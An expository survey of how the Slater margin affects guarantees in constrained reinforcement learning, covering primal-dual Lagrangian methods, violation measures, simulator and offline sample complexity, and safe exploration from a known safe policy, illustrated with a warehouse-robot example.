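# Safety margins and slack assumptions in constrained AI training guarantees

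## What a safety margin is and why guarantees assume one

Constrained training methods train a machine-learning system to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a fixed limit. The cost measures whatever the designer wants less of, such as collisions for a self-driving car, overspending for a program that bids in advertising auctions, or offensive items for a recommender system. Many theorems guarantee that such training finds a good policy (a rule, possibly random, for what to do in each situation) and keeps the cost under control during training.

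Many of those theorems assume that at least one policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. Mathematicians call this Slater's condition, and the most room any policy can achieve is the Slater margin, ρ. Papers often give the condition only one sentence, but ρ tends to appear in the denominator of the guarantee, so a bound that is reassuring at ρ = 0.1 may be worthless at ρ = 0.001.

### Putting a price on harm

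Most of the theory uses the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard treatment. The system acts in episodes. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and incurs a cost. The task is to find the policy that maximizes expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below the limit, b.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two delivery routes, and the cost of a trip is the chance that the robot hits something. The cautious route earns a reward of 0.2 and has cost s, which is zero for now. The risky route earns 1 and has cost 0.5. Expected cost per trip must not exceed b = 0.10. Always taking the risky route would break this limit, while always taking the cautious route would leave the allowance unused. The best policy randomly chooses the risky route on 20% of trips, for an expected cost of exactly 0.10 and an expected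 reward of 0.36. Such randomness is normal in CMDPs, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses that they may have no optimal deterministic policy.

Large problems are hard to solve directly with the limit in place, so a common approach replaces the limit with a price. The Lagrangian scores each policy by

reward − λ × (cost − b),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost. A policy pays for what it uses above the limit and earns a credit for what it leaves unused. At price λ the cautious route scores 0.2 + 0.1λ and the risky route 1 − 0.4λ. Below λ = 1.6 the risky route wins, above it the cautious route wins, and at 1.6 they tie.

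A primal-dual method searches for the right value of the multiplier λ, which isn't known at the start. Each round, it improves the policy using the current λ and measures the cost. It then raises λ if the cost is above b and lowers it if the cost is below b, without letting λ go negative. Efroni and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, one choosing the policy and the other the multiplier. The method is appealing in practice because each round is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem, for which good algorithms already exist.

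Even when the search finds the right value, λ = 1.6, that value doesn't determine the right policy. The two routes tie there, and so does every mixture of them, including the one that takes the risky route every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about CMDPs in general, and it affects what a primal-dual method can guarantee.

### Slater's condition

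The question of whether a suitable Lagrange multiplier always exists long predates reinforcement learning. Morton Slater addressed it in *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited*, a 1950 discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute (later the Cowles Foundation) that reissued the paper in 1959. Border's 2019 lecture notes, *Constrained optima and Lagrangean saddlepoints*, give the modern form of the result.

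When the reward is a concave function and the costs are convex, extra reward roughly gets harder to obtain and extra cost builds up faster. The best permitted point then always maximises some weighted combination of reward and unused allowance. However, the weight on reward may be zero, in which case the combination ignores reward and no finite penalty on cost will make that point optimal.

Slater's condition, which requires at least one point that satisfies every limit strictly, rules out a zero weight on reward. If that weight were zero, only unused allowance would count toward the score. The best permitted point would then score zero, because it has no allowance left on any limit with positive weight. The strictly feasible point has allowance left on every limit, so it would score more than zero, which contradicts the claim that the best permitted point has the top score. The weight on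 reward is therefore positive, and dividing through by it gives a finite λ.

A CMDP is not concave in the policy, so the classical theorem doesn't apply directly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, the best penalised reward at the right penalty weight still equals the best reward attainable under the limit. This equality is called strong duality.

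### How a margin bounds the price

The multiplier is also the slope of the best attainable reward plotted against the limit, which is why its size varies so much from problem to problem. If the robot's limit rises from 0.10 to 0.11, it can take the risky route on 22% of trips instead of 20%. Its reward then rises from 0.36 to 0.376, a gain of 0.016 for 0.01 of extra allowance, so the ratio is again 1.6.

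The margin bounds that slope from above, by a short argument that Efroni and colleagues adapt from a textbook by Amir Beck. Let R* be the best reward under the limit, and take a strictly feasible policy with reward r₀ and cost b − ρ. At the right price the highest score that any policy can reach is R*. The strictly feasible policy scores r₀ + λρ, since it earns a credit of λ on each unit of allowance it leaves unused. Its score can't exceed the highest one, so r₀ + λρ ≤ R*, and therefore

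λ ≤ (R* − r₀) / ρ.

If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1 and the multiplier is at most 1/ρ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states the bound in this simpler form. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward of at most 1, the bound becomes H/ρ.

Many proofs need a ceiling on the multiplier, and that ceiling must be above the true multiplier. If the robot's multiplier is held at 1 or below, then at λ = 1 the risky route scores 0.6 against 0.3 for the cautious one, and training would choose the risky route on every trip, however long it ran. A high enough ceiling allows a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking the limit. Breaking the limit by an amount u can gain at most u times the true multiplier in reward, so a penalty of twice the true multiplier per unit is enough. Efroni and colleagues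 state this as a lemma. If the ceiling C is at least twice the true multiplier, and a policy's shortfall in reward plus C times its violation is at most δ, then the violation is at most 2δ/C.

Making the cautious route less safe shrinks the margin. The best mixture then takes the risky route with probability (0.10 − s)/(0.5 − s), and the multiplier is 0.8/(0.5 − s).

| Cost s of the cautious route | Margin ρ | Share of risky trips | Best reward | True multiplier λ | Cap 1/ρ |
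|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.36 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.4% | 0.22 | 1.95 | 100 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.25% | 0.202 | 1.995 | 1,000 |

The cap grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while the true multiplier rises by about a quarter. The sharper bound, with R* − r₀ in the numerator, is exact in every row because the reward given up by playing safe shrinks along with the margin. But designers generally don't know R* before training, so they have to rely on 1/ρ, and a guarantee based on 1/ρ can become far weaker even when the problem is barely harder.

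A small margin can make the actual multiplier large, not just the cap on it. Suppose the robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1 instead of one of two routes, with reward x and cost x². Standing still has zero cost, so the margin equals the limit. Under a limit of ρ, the best speed and the best reward are both √ρ, and the slope of the best reward with respect to the limit is λ = 1/(2√ρ). Mixing speeds doesn't help, because a mixture has a higher cost than driving steadily at its average speed. The multiplier is 5 at ρ = 0.01 and 50 at ρ = 0.0001. The caps, 100 and 10,000, are still far too high, but the multiplier does grow without bound as the margin approaches zero.

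The two cases differ in how much reward a little more harm allows. At very low speeds, going slightly faster adds almost no harm, so a tight limit rules out nearly harmless reward, and the last bit of permitted harm adds a lot of reward. With the two routes, reward rises with harm at a fixed rate. Someone who knows only that ρ is small can't tell which of these situations they are in.

### When there is no slack at all

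If the robot's limit is zero, it may only stand still. With the sign of x flipped and x allowed to be any number, this becomes a textbook problem: minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0. The only permitted point is x = 0. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising x + λx², which has the solution x = −1/(2λ). Raising λ brings the solution closer to zero, but it stays below zero at every finite λ. Slater's own example, as Border reports it, is the same problem with x replaced by 1 − x: maximise x subject to −(1 − x)² ≥ 0. In a plot of best reward against the limit, the curve is vertical at the permitted point, so it has no finite slope there.

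CMDPs with finitely many states and actions avoid this failure. A policy can be written as a table of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, called an occupancy measure. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and the rules that make a table valid are also linear, so the problem is a linear program. Border explains that linear programs don't need Slater's condition because their graphs have flat faces and corners. A corner may have a vertical supporting line, but if it does, it also has a sloping one.

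In the two-route example this happens at s = 0.10, where the cautious route uses up the whole allowance and the margin is zero. Any multiplier of 2 or more then works, so a finite multiplier exists even without a margin, which raises the question of why guarantees assume one.

Without a margin, the designer can't bound the multiplier in advance. The figure of 2 depends on the risky route having cost 0.5. If that route had cost 0.101 instead, just over the limit, the smallest workable multiplier would be 0.8/0.001 = 800, and at a cost of 0.1001 it would be 8,000. Each of these problems has a finite multiplier, but no single bound covers them all. When s = 0, the margin is 0.10. A risky route with cost 0.101 then gives a multiplier of about 7.9, and the designer knows before anyone has explored the alternatives that no other route, whatever its cost, can push it above 10.

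### A margin that exists, a margin of known size, a policy in hand

Slater's condition holds if at least one policy satisfies the constraints with slack. Nobody needs to know which policy that is or how much slack it has. Theorems differ widely in how much of this knowledge they require.

Some guarantees require a value for the margin. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies environments that change over time, and one of its two alternative conditions gives the designer a constant that bounds the available slack from below in every episode. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the margin among its algorithm's inputs and uses it to cap the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. Whoever runs such an algorithm must supply a figure before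 training, and overestimating the margin is dangerous. If an operator believed that the robot's margin ρ was 1 when it was 0.10, and capped the multiplier at 1/ρ, the cap would be 1, at which the risky route always scores higher.

Others need a starting policy. The algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) is given a strictly feasible policy and upper bounds on its expected costs. The gap between those bounds and the limits is the input margin, d. The algorithm is not given the Slater margin ρ, which is never smaller than d and can be much larger. Suppose the warehouse already runs the robot on the risky route for 18% of trips, at an expected cost of 0.09. Using that practice as the starting policy gives d = 0.01, even though ρ is 0.10, meaning that a policy with ten times the margin exists.

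Having a policy with measured slack d partly settles the other two matters, because it shows that a margin exists and is at least d, so the multiplier is at most 1/d. But someone can know for certain that ρ = 0.10 without knowing which policy achieves it. A safe policy also doesn't meet Zuo and Stradi's requirement if nobody has measured or bounded its cost.

The literature often fails to separate the assumption that a strictly feasible policy exists from the stronger assumption that one is known. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) assumes only existence, and calls this "mild in practice" because people usually know of such a policy. That reason would support the stronger assumption too, but it gives no grounds for assuming existence when no such policy is known. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with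 Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the two assumptions but defend the stronger one in much the same way, arguing that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint.

This argument is convincing for a robot that can be parked. It is less convincing for a car on a motorway or a system that schedules medical treatment, where doing nothing can also cause harm, and it fails when the limit is exactly zero, as in some robot simulations. The argument also doesn't establish how large the margin is. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues, 2022) notes in its comparison of methods that Slater's parameter "could be small", and two of the iteration counts it compares grow as the parameter shrinks.

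### What the guarantees promise

The policy changes over many episodes of learning. The standard measure of the reward lost during learning is regret, which is the difference in expected reward between the best permitted policy and the policy actually used, summed over T episodes. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than T, typically like √T. Ignoring constant factors, regret would then be about a thousand units after a million episodes, or a thousandth of a unit per episode.

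Violations have no single standard measure. Writing cₜ for the expected cost of the policy used in episode t, three guarantees appear in the literature:

- **Small net violation.** The sum of cₜ − b over all episodes stays small. Safe episodes offset unsafe ones.
- **Small positive violation.** The sum of only the excesses, max(0, cₜ − b), stays small. Nothing offsets them.
- **No violation in any episode.** cₜ ≤ b every time, usually with high probability.

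A run of the primal-dual loop on the two-route robot shows how far apart the first two can be. The run uses s = 0, starts the price at zero, changes it by 0.1 times the measured excess or slack, and breaks ties in favor of the cautious route. For the first 40 episodes the price is too low, and the robot takes the risky route every time. It then repeats a cycle of one risky episode for every four cautious ones. After 1,000 episodes it has taken the risky route 232 times. Net violation is 16 and has stopped growing, so its average per episode approaches zero. Positive violation is 92.8 and rises by 0.4 every five episodes for as long as the loop runs. The average reward over the cycle is 0.36, exactly the optimum. The loop therefore succeeds as measured by regret and net violation, but it never settles on a policy that both respects the limit and earns that reward.

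The margin on cautious episodes offsets the overshoot on risky ones. Each risky episode exceeds the limit by 0.4, and each cautious one stays 0.10 below it, so four cautious episodes offset one risky one. With s = 0.09, a cautious episode would stay only 0.01 below the limit, and it would take forty to offset one risky episode.

Efroni and colleagues called the problem "error cancellations". They bounded positive violation for algorithms that solve the linear program directly, but only net violation for their price-based algorithms, and they thought this difference was not just a result of how their proofs worked. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) later confirmed this in experiments. The plain primal-dual method can accumulate violation in proportion to the number of episodes when cancellation is not allowed, while a version with an added regularising term did not.

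Whether net violation is good enough depends on the harm. Ding and Lavaei defend it for supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only need to balance over the long run. Stradi and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car, where avoiding a later collision doesn't undo an earlier crash. Both are right about their own examples, but most of what people mean by AI safety seems closer to the self-driving case.

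The guarantees also require different assumptions, which Stradi and colleagues set out in one framework. If some policy meets the limits, perhaps with no slack, they can make total positive violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If a strictly feasible policy exists but nobody knows it, they can keep total positive violation below a constant, however long training runs. To rule out violation in every episode, they need to know such a policy in advance. They cite an earlier proof that, even in very simple problems, no algorithm can have slowly growing regret and be safe in every episode without some further assumption. This is because the algorithm has no data on costs in the first episode, so it can't tell which policies are safe.

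All of these measures, even the strictest, use expected cost. The loop sends the robot down the risky route every fifth trip. Another policy could choose that route at random on each trip, with probability 0.2. This random policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.10 on every trip, so it never violates the limit, while the loop violates it on one trip in five. Both policies would cause the same number of collisions on average.

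## Learning from a simulator when the final policy may not break the limit

A robot that hits shelves in a simulator harms no one, so only the final policy has to respect the limit. The remaining question is how many simulated steps, or samples, the learner needs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) largely settled this for problems small enough to list every state. The number of samples does not depend on the Slater margin ρ if the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, but it grows as 1/ρ² if the policy may not exceed the limit at all.

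The problems have S states and A actions and run forever, with discounting. A reward or cost that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the total cost is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The simulator, which this literature calls a generative model, takes any state and action and returns one random next state. Each query is one sample. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities, which are harder to learn.

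Vaswani and colleagues set two goals, both for a chosen error ε:

- **Relaxed feasibility.** The policy's reward is within ε of the best permitted reward, and its cost is at most b + ε.
- **Strict feasibility.** The reward is again within ε of the best, and the cost is at most b.

Either guarantee can fail with a small probability that the designer chooses in advance. Reducing that probability takes few extra samples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the probability's inverse.

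### The algorithm

One algorithm serves both goals, with different settings:

1. Query the simulator N times for every combination of state and action, and count how often each next state follows. These frequencies form an empirical model, and the learner doesn't need the simulator again.
2. Replace the limit b with a shifted limit b′, which is looser than b for the relaxed goal and tighter for the strict one.
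3. Run the primal-dual loop on the empirical model for T rounds, with b′ as the limit. Each round solves one unconstrained problem exactly, and the multiplier λ starts at zero and never exceeds a cap U.
4. Return a mixture: pick one of the T policies at random and follow it.

The algorithm uses the same data to select the policies and to estimate their costs, so a policy might look safe only because of a fluke in the data. To rule this out for the proof, the algorithm also rounds λ to a grid, which leaves a finite number of unconstrained problems, and adds a tiny random amount to each reward, which gives each of those problems a clear best action. The proof can then bound the estimation error for all the policies at once.

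In the warehouse example, the primal-dual loop alternated between two routes and never settled on one. Returning a mixture avoids this problem. The mixture's expected cost is the average over all rounds, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. After 1,000 rounds, the warehouse mixture has an expected cost of 0.116 against a limit of 0.10, and the excess shrinks toward zero as the loop continues.

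However, the guarantee averages over the random choice of policy. About 23% of the picks from that warehouse mixture give a robot that takes the risky route on every trip, at a cost of 0.5. A company that draws one policy and installs it permanently could end up with a robot far over the limit, even if the mixture meets the strict goal exactly.

### When a small violation is allowed

For the relaxed goal, the algorithm needs about

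SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning without any constraint takes the same number, so in this sense the limit is free.

The permitted violation takes the margin's place, so the margin doesn't appear. The algorithm loosens the limit to b′ = b + 3ε/8. If some policy meets the real limit, it has slack of at least 3ε/8 under the loosened one, even if ρ is zero. The multiplier λ then can't be much larger than 1/(ε(1−γ)), by the same argument that bounds it in terms of the margin. The designer chose ε and so knows this cap. An earlier analysis by Bai and colleagues had a factor of 1/ρ² even for the relaxed goal, and Vaswani and colleagues showed that the factor was unnecessary.

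### When no violation is allowed

For the strict goal, the requirement rises to about

SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²).

The algorithm now has to tighten the limit b by Δ, because the empirical model is slightly wrong and the loop stops slightly short of the optimum. If Δ is larger than the sum of these two errors, the real cost stays at or below b.

Tightening the constraint also lowers the reward, at a rate given by the multiplier λ. The proof bounds the loss by 2Δλ, and bounds λ by roughly 2/(ρ(1−γ)) because the tightened problem keeps at least half of the original margin. The loss is therefore at most about 4Δ/(ρ(1−γ)). Keeping it well below ε requires a Δ proportional to ερ(1−γ), and the proof uses Δ = ερ(1−γ)/40.

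The strict goal needs many samples because Δ is so small. With N samples for each state and action, the error in an estimated cost is about 1/√((1−γ)³N). Getting the error below Δ takes about 1/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples, and substituting ερ(1−γ) for Δ gives the exponent of five on 1/(1−γ) and the factor of 1/ρ². The margin also appears in the cap on the multiplier, U = 8/(ρ(1−γ)), which affects the number of rounds.

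The strict requirement is 1/((1−γ)²ρ²) times the relaxed one. This factor is the square of the ratio of the largest possible total cost to the margin. The table gives the settings for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, and every column except the last includes the constants from the proofs.

| Goal | Margin ρ | Change to the limit | Cap U | Rounds T | Samples, relative to the relaxed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
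| Relaxed | any, even 0 | loosened by 0.19 | 128 | 4 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| Strict | 1 | tightened by 0.00125 | 80 | 4 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| Strict | 0.1 | tightened by 0.000125 | 800 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

Even a margin of 1, a tenth of the cost range here, multiplies the number of samples by a hundred. This increase disappears only at ρ = 10, where the limit is so loose that no policy could break it. Rounds use computing time but no samples. However, their number grows as 1/ρ⁴, and 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds are too many to run. The settings make a worst-case proof work but are poorly suited to practical use.

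The tightening covers sampling error and unfinished optimisation, but not differences between the simulator and the real world. In the bottom row, Δ is one part in 80,000 of the cost range, so if the simulator understates a policy's total cost by more than that, the policy could break the real limit while appearing to meet it in simulation. For physical systems, I expect this mismatch to matter well before the number of samples does.

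### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: any algorithm that reliably meets the strict goal needs about SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) samples on some problems. They explain the intuition with a choice between two options. One has reward 1/(1−γ) and cost b + ρ, while the other has reward 0 and cost b − ρ. The best permitted policy picks each option half the time.

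With γ = 0.9, the rewarding option earns 10 and the best policy earns 5. If the learner overestimates the cost of the safe option by 0.01 and gets everything else right, then with ρ = 1 it picks the safe option 50.3% of the time and loses 0.025 of reward. With ρ = 0.1, the same error raises the share to 52.6% and the loss to 0.26. If the learner instead underestimates the cost by 0.01, its policy breaks the limit by about 0.005 for either value of ρ. Because the direction of the error is unknown, the learner has to be cautious, and even slight caution loses much more reward when the margin is small.

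The full proof builds this difficulty into a large problem. A tree of routing states leads to many nearly identical places where the policy can earn reward at a cost above the limit, and it must balance these visits with visits to a safe place that earns nothing. In one version, a single action somewhere in the tree has a slightly lower cost than the rest. Its direct effect on reward is far smaller than ε, so a learner without a constraint could ignore it. Under the limit, however, the lower cost lets the policy visit the rewarding place more often, which raises the total reward by at least ε. The learner therefore has to test every action in every state precisely enough to find that action or establish that there isn't one.

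This bound describes the hardest problems at each margin. In the two-option example the true multiplier is 5/ρ, but in the two-route warehouse it stays below 2. A learner designed for the warehouse problem could use a much larger Δ, as long as the tightened limit still fitted inside the margin.

### Finding out the margin

The pseudocode takes the margin ρ as an input. An operator who enters half the true margin collects four times as many samples and runs sixteen times as many rounds as necessary, but keeps the guarantee. If the margin entered is far too large, the operator collects too few samples, the cap may be below the true multiplier, and the tightened limit may be impossible to meet.

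Vaswani and colleagues reply that the algorithm can use an estimate instead, and they show how to find ρ to within a factor of two with about SA/((1−γ)³ρ²) additional samples. The search is for the policy with the lowest cost, regardless of reward. It starts with an error tolerance as wide as the whole cost range and compares the lowest estimated cost with the limit. If the gap is at least nine times the tolerance, the search stops and returns the gap. Otherwise it halves the tolerance, which requires about four times as many samples, and repeats the comparison.

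This is a good answer when a margin exists. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the formula for the search gives 1/400 of the value that the formula for learning the policy gives, ignoring constants. The search also doesn't need to start from a safe policy, because violations in the simulator are harmless.

When ρ is zero, the search never ends. The estimated gap is then pure sampling error, which stays within the current accuracy and so never reaches the stopping threshold of nine times that accuracy. Each halving shrinks the error bound and the threshold together. An operator can stop at a fixed budget, but learns only that ρ is less than ten times the last accuracy reached, and the algorithm needs a lower bound on ρ to set its cap and its tightened limit. The operator also can't tell whether the margin is tiny or zero, or whether every policy narrowly breaks the limit.

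If every policy breaks the limit by a clear amount, the search still stops, because its test uses only the size of the gap. The operator has to check the gap's sign before treating the result as a margin.

### Several limits, long-run averages and larger problems

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the algorithm to m limits at once. The relaxed requirement grows in proportion to m and still doesn't involve ρ, while the strict requirement grows as m³/ρ². The cube may not be necessary. The paper cites an earlier bound by Bai and colleagues that grows only in proportion to m, though with an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). Ignoring constants, the earlier bound is smaller at γ = 0.9 when there are four or more limits.

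The margin can also shrink when limits combine, because a single policy must have slack under all of them. Suppose a robot's slow route never causes a collision but makes 30% of deliveries late, while its fast route is never late but causes a collision on 20% of trips. The limits are 10% for collisions and 15% for lateness. Taken alone, the collision limit has a margin of 0.10 and the lateness limit has a margin of 0.15. Together they permit only an even split between the routes, which reaches both limits exactly, so ρ is zero and the strict bound is infinite.

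Discounting gives little weight to distant harm, which is a problem in some applications. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) instead uses long-run average reward and cost per step. Two quantities replace the discount factor. H bounds how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost relative to the long-run average, and B bounds the expected time before the system settles into states that it keeps revisiting. The relaxed goal takes about SA(B+H)/ε² samples, and the strict goal takes 1/ρ² times as many. Average cost per step lies between 0 and 1, so the factor 1/ρ² is again the squared ratio of the cost range to the margin.

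Wei and colleagues prove that the factor of 1/ρ² is unavoidable here too, but the part of their lower bound that involves B covers only algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. For the strict goal, the operator must supply values for H and B and a positive number no larger than the true margin.

All these bounds depend on the number of states, so they don't help with problems that have too many states to list. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) keeps the simulator and the two goals but assumes a linear structure, in which a fixed number of features, k, describes each state and action. A master's thesis by Xingtu Liu gives bounds for this setting that depend on k instead of S and A. Requiring that the final policy never break the limit still increases the number of samples needed by the same factor.

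| Setting | Small violation allowed | No violation allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit, discounted (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | 1/((1−γ)²ρ²) |
| m limits, discounted (Buckley and colleagues) | mSA/((1−γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ρ²) | m²/((1−γ)²ρ²) |
| One limit, long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B+H)/ε² | SA(B+H)/(ε²ρ²) | 1/ρ² |
| One limit, k features, discounted (Liu) | k²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | k²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ρ²) | 1/((1−γ)²ρ²) |

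### Learning from fixed data

Often the learner has no simulator, only records of what an earlier system did. It can't collect more samples where its estimates are uncertain, so it can't run the halving search. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) gives an algorithm for this case that achieves zero violation with high probability. The number of samples it needs depends on a coverage coefficient, C*, which is large when the best policy often visits situations that are rare in the data.

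The margin appears in the same two places as before. The algorithm tightens each limit in proportion to the margin and caps the multipliers at a level inversely proportional to it. The abstract states a requirement that doesn't include the margin, but the full theorem has a factor of 1/ρ². For users who don't know C*, Chen and colleagues offer a version that tries a value and doubles it until the results stop improving. They offer nothing similar for the margin and assume throughout that the user knows it. They also assume that the slack exists among policies that the data cover adequately, so a very cautious policy that the earlier system never tried may not help.

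They then prove that some margin is necessary. For any learning algorithm and any number of samples N, there is a problem with a single limit, and a data set with good coverage, on which the algorithm's policy has an expected violation of at least about √(SC/((1−γ)³N)), where C is the ceiling on the coverage coefficient. (The violation can't exceed the cost range, so the bound stops there when N is small.)

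The proof of the impossibility theorem adapts a construction that Chen and colleagues first use for their lower bound on samples. They build many copies of a small decision problem, in which certain actions lead to a good or a bad outcome with probabilities slightly different from one half. A hidden sign for each action determines which outcome is more likely. They make the difference too small for an algorithm to learn the signs from N samples, and choose an exponentially large set of sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of their positions. Fano's inequality, a standard result from information theory, then implies that every algorithm guesses badly on some pattern. A bad guess loses reward or breaks a limit in the original construction, and the impossibility proof adapts this to force a violation.

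A simpler case shows why the missing margin matters. Suppose the limit is 0.50 and there are two actions, one with a cost of exactly 0.50 and the other with a cost of 0.505, but the learner has too little data to tell which is which. The only policy within the limit is to always take the lower-cost action. A learner that picks the first action with probability p exceeds the limit by 0.005 × (1 − p) if that action has the lower cost, and by 0.005 × p if it doesn't. The average excess over these two cases is 0.0025 for any p, so mixing the actions doesn't reduce it. More data would reveal which action has the lower cost, but a smaller difference between the costs would cause the same problem.

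Adding a third action with a known cost of 0.40 creates a margin of 0.10. The learner can take this safe action about 2.5% of the time and split the rest evenly between the two uncertain actions. Its expected cost is then below 0.50 in both cases, so it doesn't need to find out which uncertain action has the lower cost.

The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation across all problems from data alone, but some problems without a margin can still be solved without violations. For example, if a robot may cause no collisions at all and its designers know that standing still causes none, they can satisfy the limit without any data. The unavoidable violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the data grow, the same rate at which the relaxed goal improves in the simulator.

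## Learning without a single violation, starting from a known safe policy

A learner that practises on a real system can do damage from its first episode. For serious harms, a designer may therefore want the strictest guarantee, that the policy used in every episode has an expected cost of at most b. Algorithms that offer this guarantee start from a supplied safe policy. The slack of that policy, the input margin d, limits how often they can experiment. Research between 2021 and 2026 greatly reduced the disadvantage of a small d but did not eliminate it.

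### Why somebody has to supply a safe policy

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that safety in every episode requires some further assumption. Without one, regret generally grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner keeps losing a fixed average amount of reward per round. Stradi and colleagues point out that this happens even in a multi-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's results.

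A known safe policy lets the learner avoid a violation in the first round, when it has no cost data, but the policy also needs slack. In their conference slides, Bernasconi and colleagues show that regret grows in proportion to T if the known policy's cost equals the limit. If its cost is below the limit by d, regret of about √T/d is possible.

The warehouse robot, with its limit of 0.10 collisions per trip, shows why. Suppose the only known policy has an expected cost of exactly 0.10. An untested route might hit something every time, so using it on any share of the trips could push the expected cost over the limit, and the learner has to keep repeating the known policy. If the known policy's expected cost is 0.09, the learner can try the untested route on one trip in 91. If it is zero, the learner can try the route on one trip in ten.

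### Running the safe policy until the data are good enough

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), gave an early algorithm of this kind, OptPess-LP. It receives a safe policy and that policy's expected cost, but knows nothing about the environment's rewards, costs or transition probabilities. In each episode it does the following:

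1. Estimate all three from past episodes, with an error bar for each state and action that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.
2. Add a multiple of the error bar to each estimated cost, and a larger multiple to each estimated reward.
3. Calculate the safe policy's expected cost using the inflated costs. If it is above the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, run the safe policy.
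4. Otherwise, look at all policies whose inflated cost is within the limit, and run the one with the highest inflated reward.

Inflating the costs keeps the learner safe, while inflating the rewards draws it toward states and actions it has rarely visited. The multiple used to inflate the rewards has to be large because the inflated costs may rule out the best policy. A blend of the best policy and the safe one is still allowed, and the bonus has to make up for the reward lost by blending. The multiple therefore contains the factor H/d, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The same ratio caps the Lagrange multiplier.

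When d is below 1, the regret is about √T/d + 1/d², ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The second term covers the opening phase, when the algorithm runs only the safe policy.

The initial phase, in which the algorithm runs only the supplied safe policy, can be very long. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and called its performance "singularly bad" because it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches. One of their test problems has three states in a circle and two actions, moving on and staying put. An episode has six steps, each stay costs 1, and the cost limit is 3. The supplied policy has an expected cost of 0.6. For a million planned episodes and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in OptPess-LP require at least 230,000 episodes on the supplied policy before the algorithm tries anything else.

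DOPE, the algorithm that Bura and colleagues proposed, is optimistic about the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. It searches over policies and plausible environments together, and can choose a policy if its inflated cost stays within the limit in at least one plausible environment. The rest of the inflation covers the risk that the true environment is worse. Optimism about the transitions reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states, but the bound is still proportional to 1/d. DOPE also starts by running the safe policy for about 1/d² episodes.

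In 20 runs on each problem, DOPE's regret began to level off much sooner than OptPess-LP's, and neither algorithm broke the limit. But Bura and colleagues computed each safe policy by solving the problem exactly, with the limit cut to a fifth of its real value. This left a generous slack of 80% of the limit. An operator who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't compute a policy this way.

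Safe policies closer to the limit also gave somewhat lower regret in experiments, although the factor of 1/d in the bound suggests higher regret. A policy that uses more of the allowance usually gets more reward, which matters when the learner runs it for a long time. The bound covers the worst case and doesn't account for the safe policy's reward.

### Mixing in untested policies

S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes, experiments from the first episode. Each time, it picks a promising candidate policy and calculates w, a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's expected cost. If w is within the limit, S-OPS runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the safe policy with probability

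λ = (w − b) / (w − β),

and the candidate the rest of the time. Here β is the stated cost of the safe policy, and λ is a probability, not a price. The rule comes from setting the expected cost of the mixture, λβ + (1 − λ)w, equal to b. With several limits, S-OPS uses the largest λ that any of them requires.

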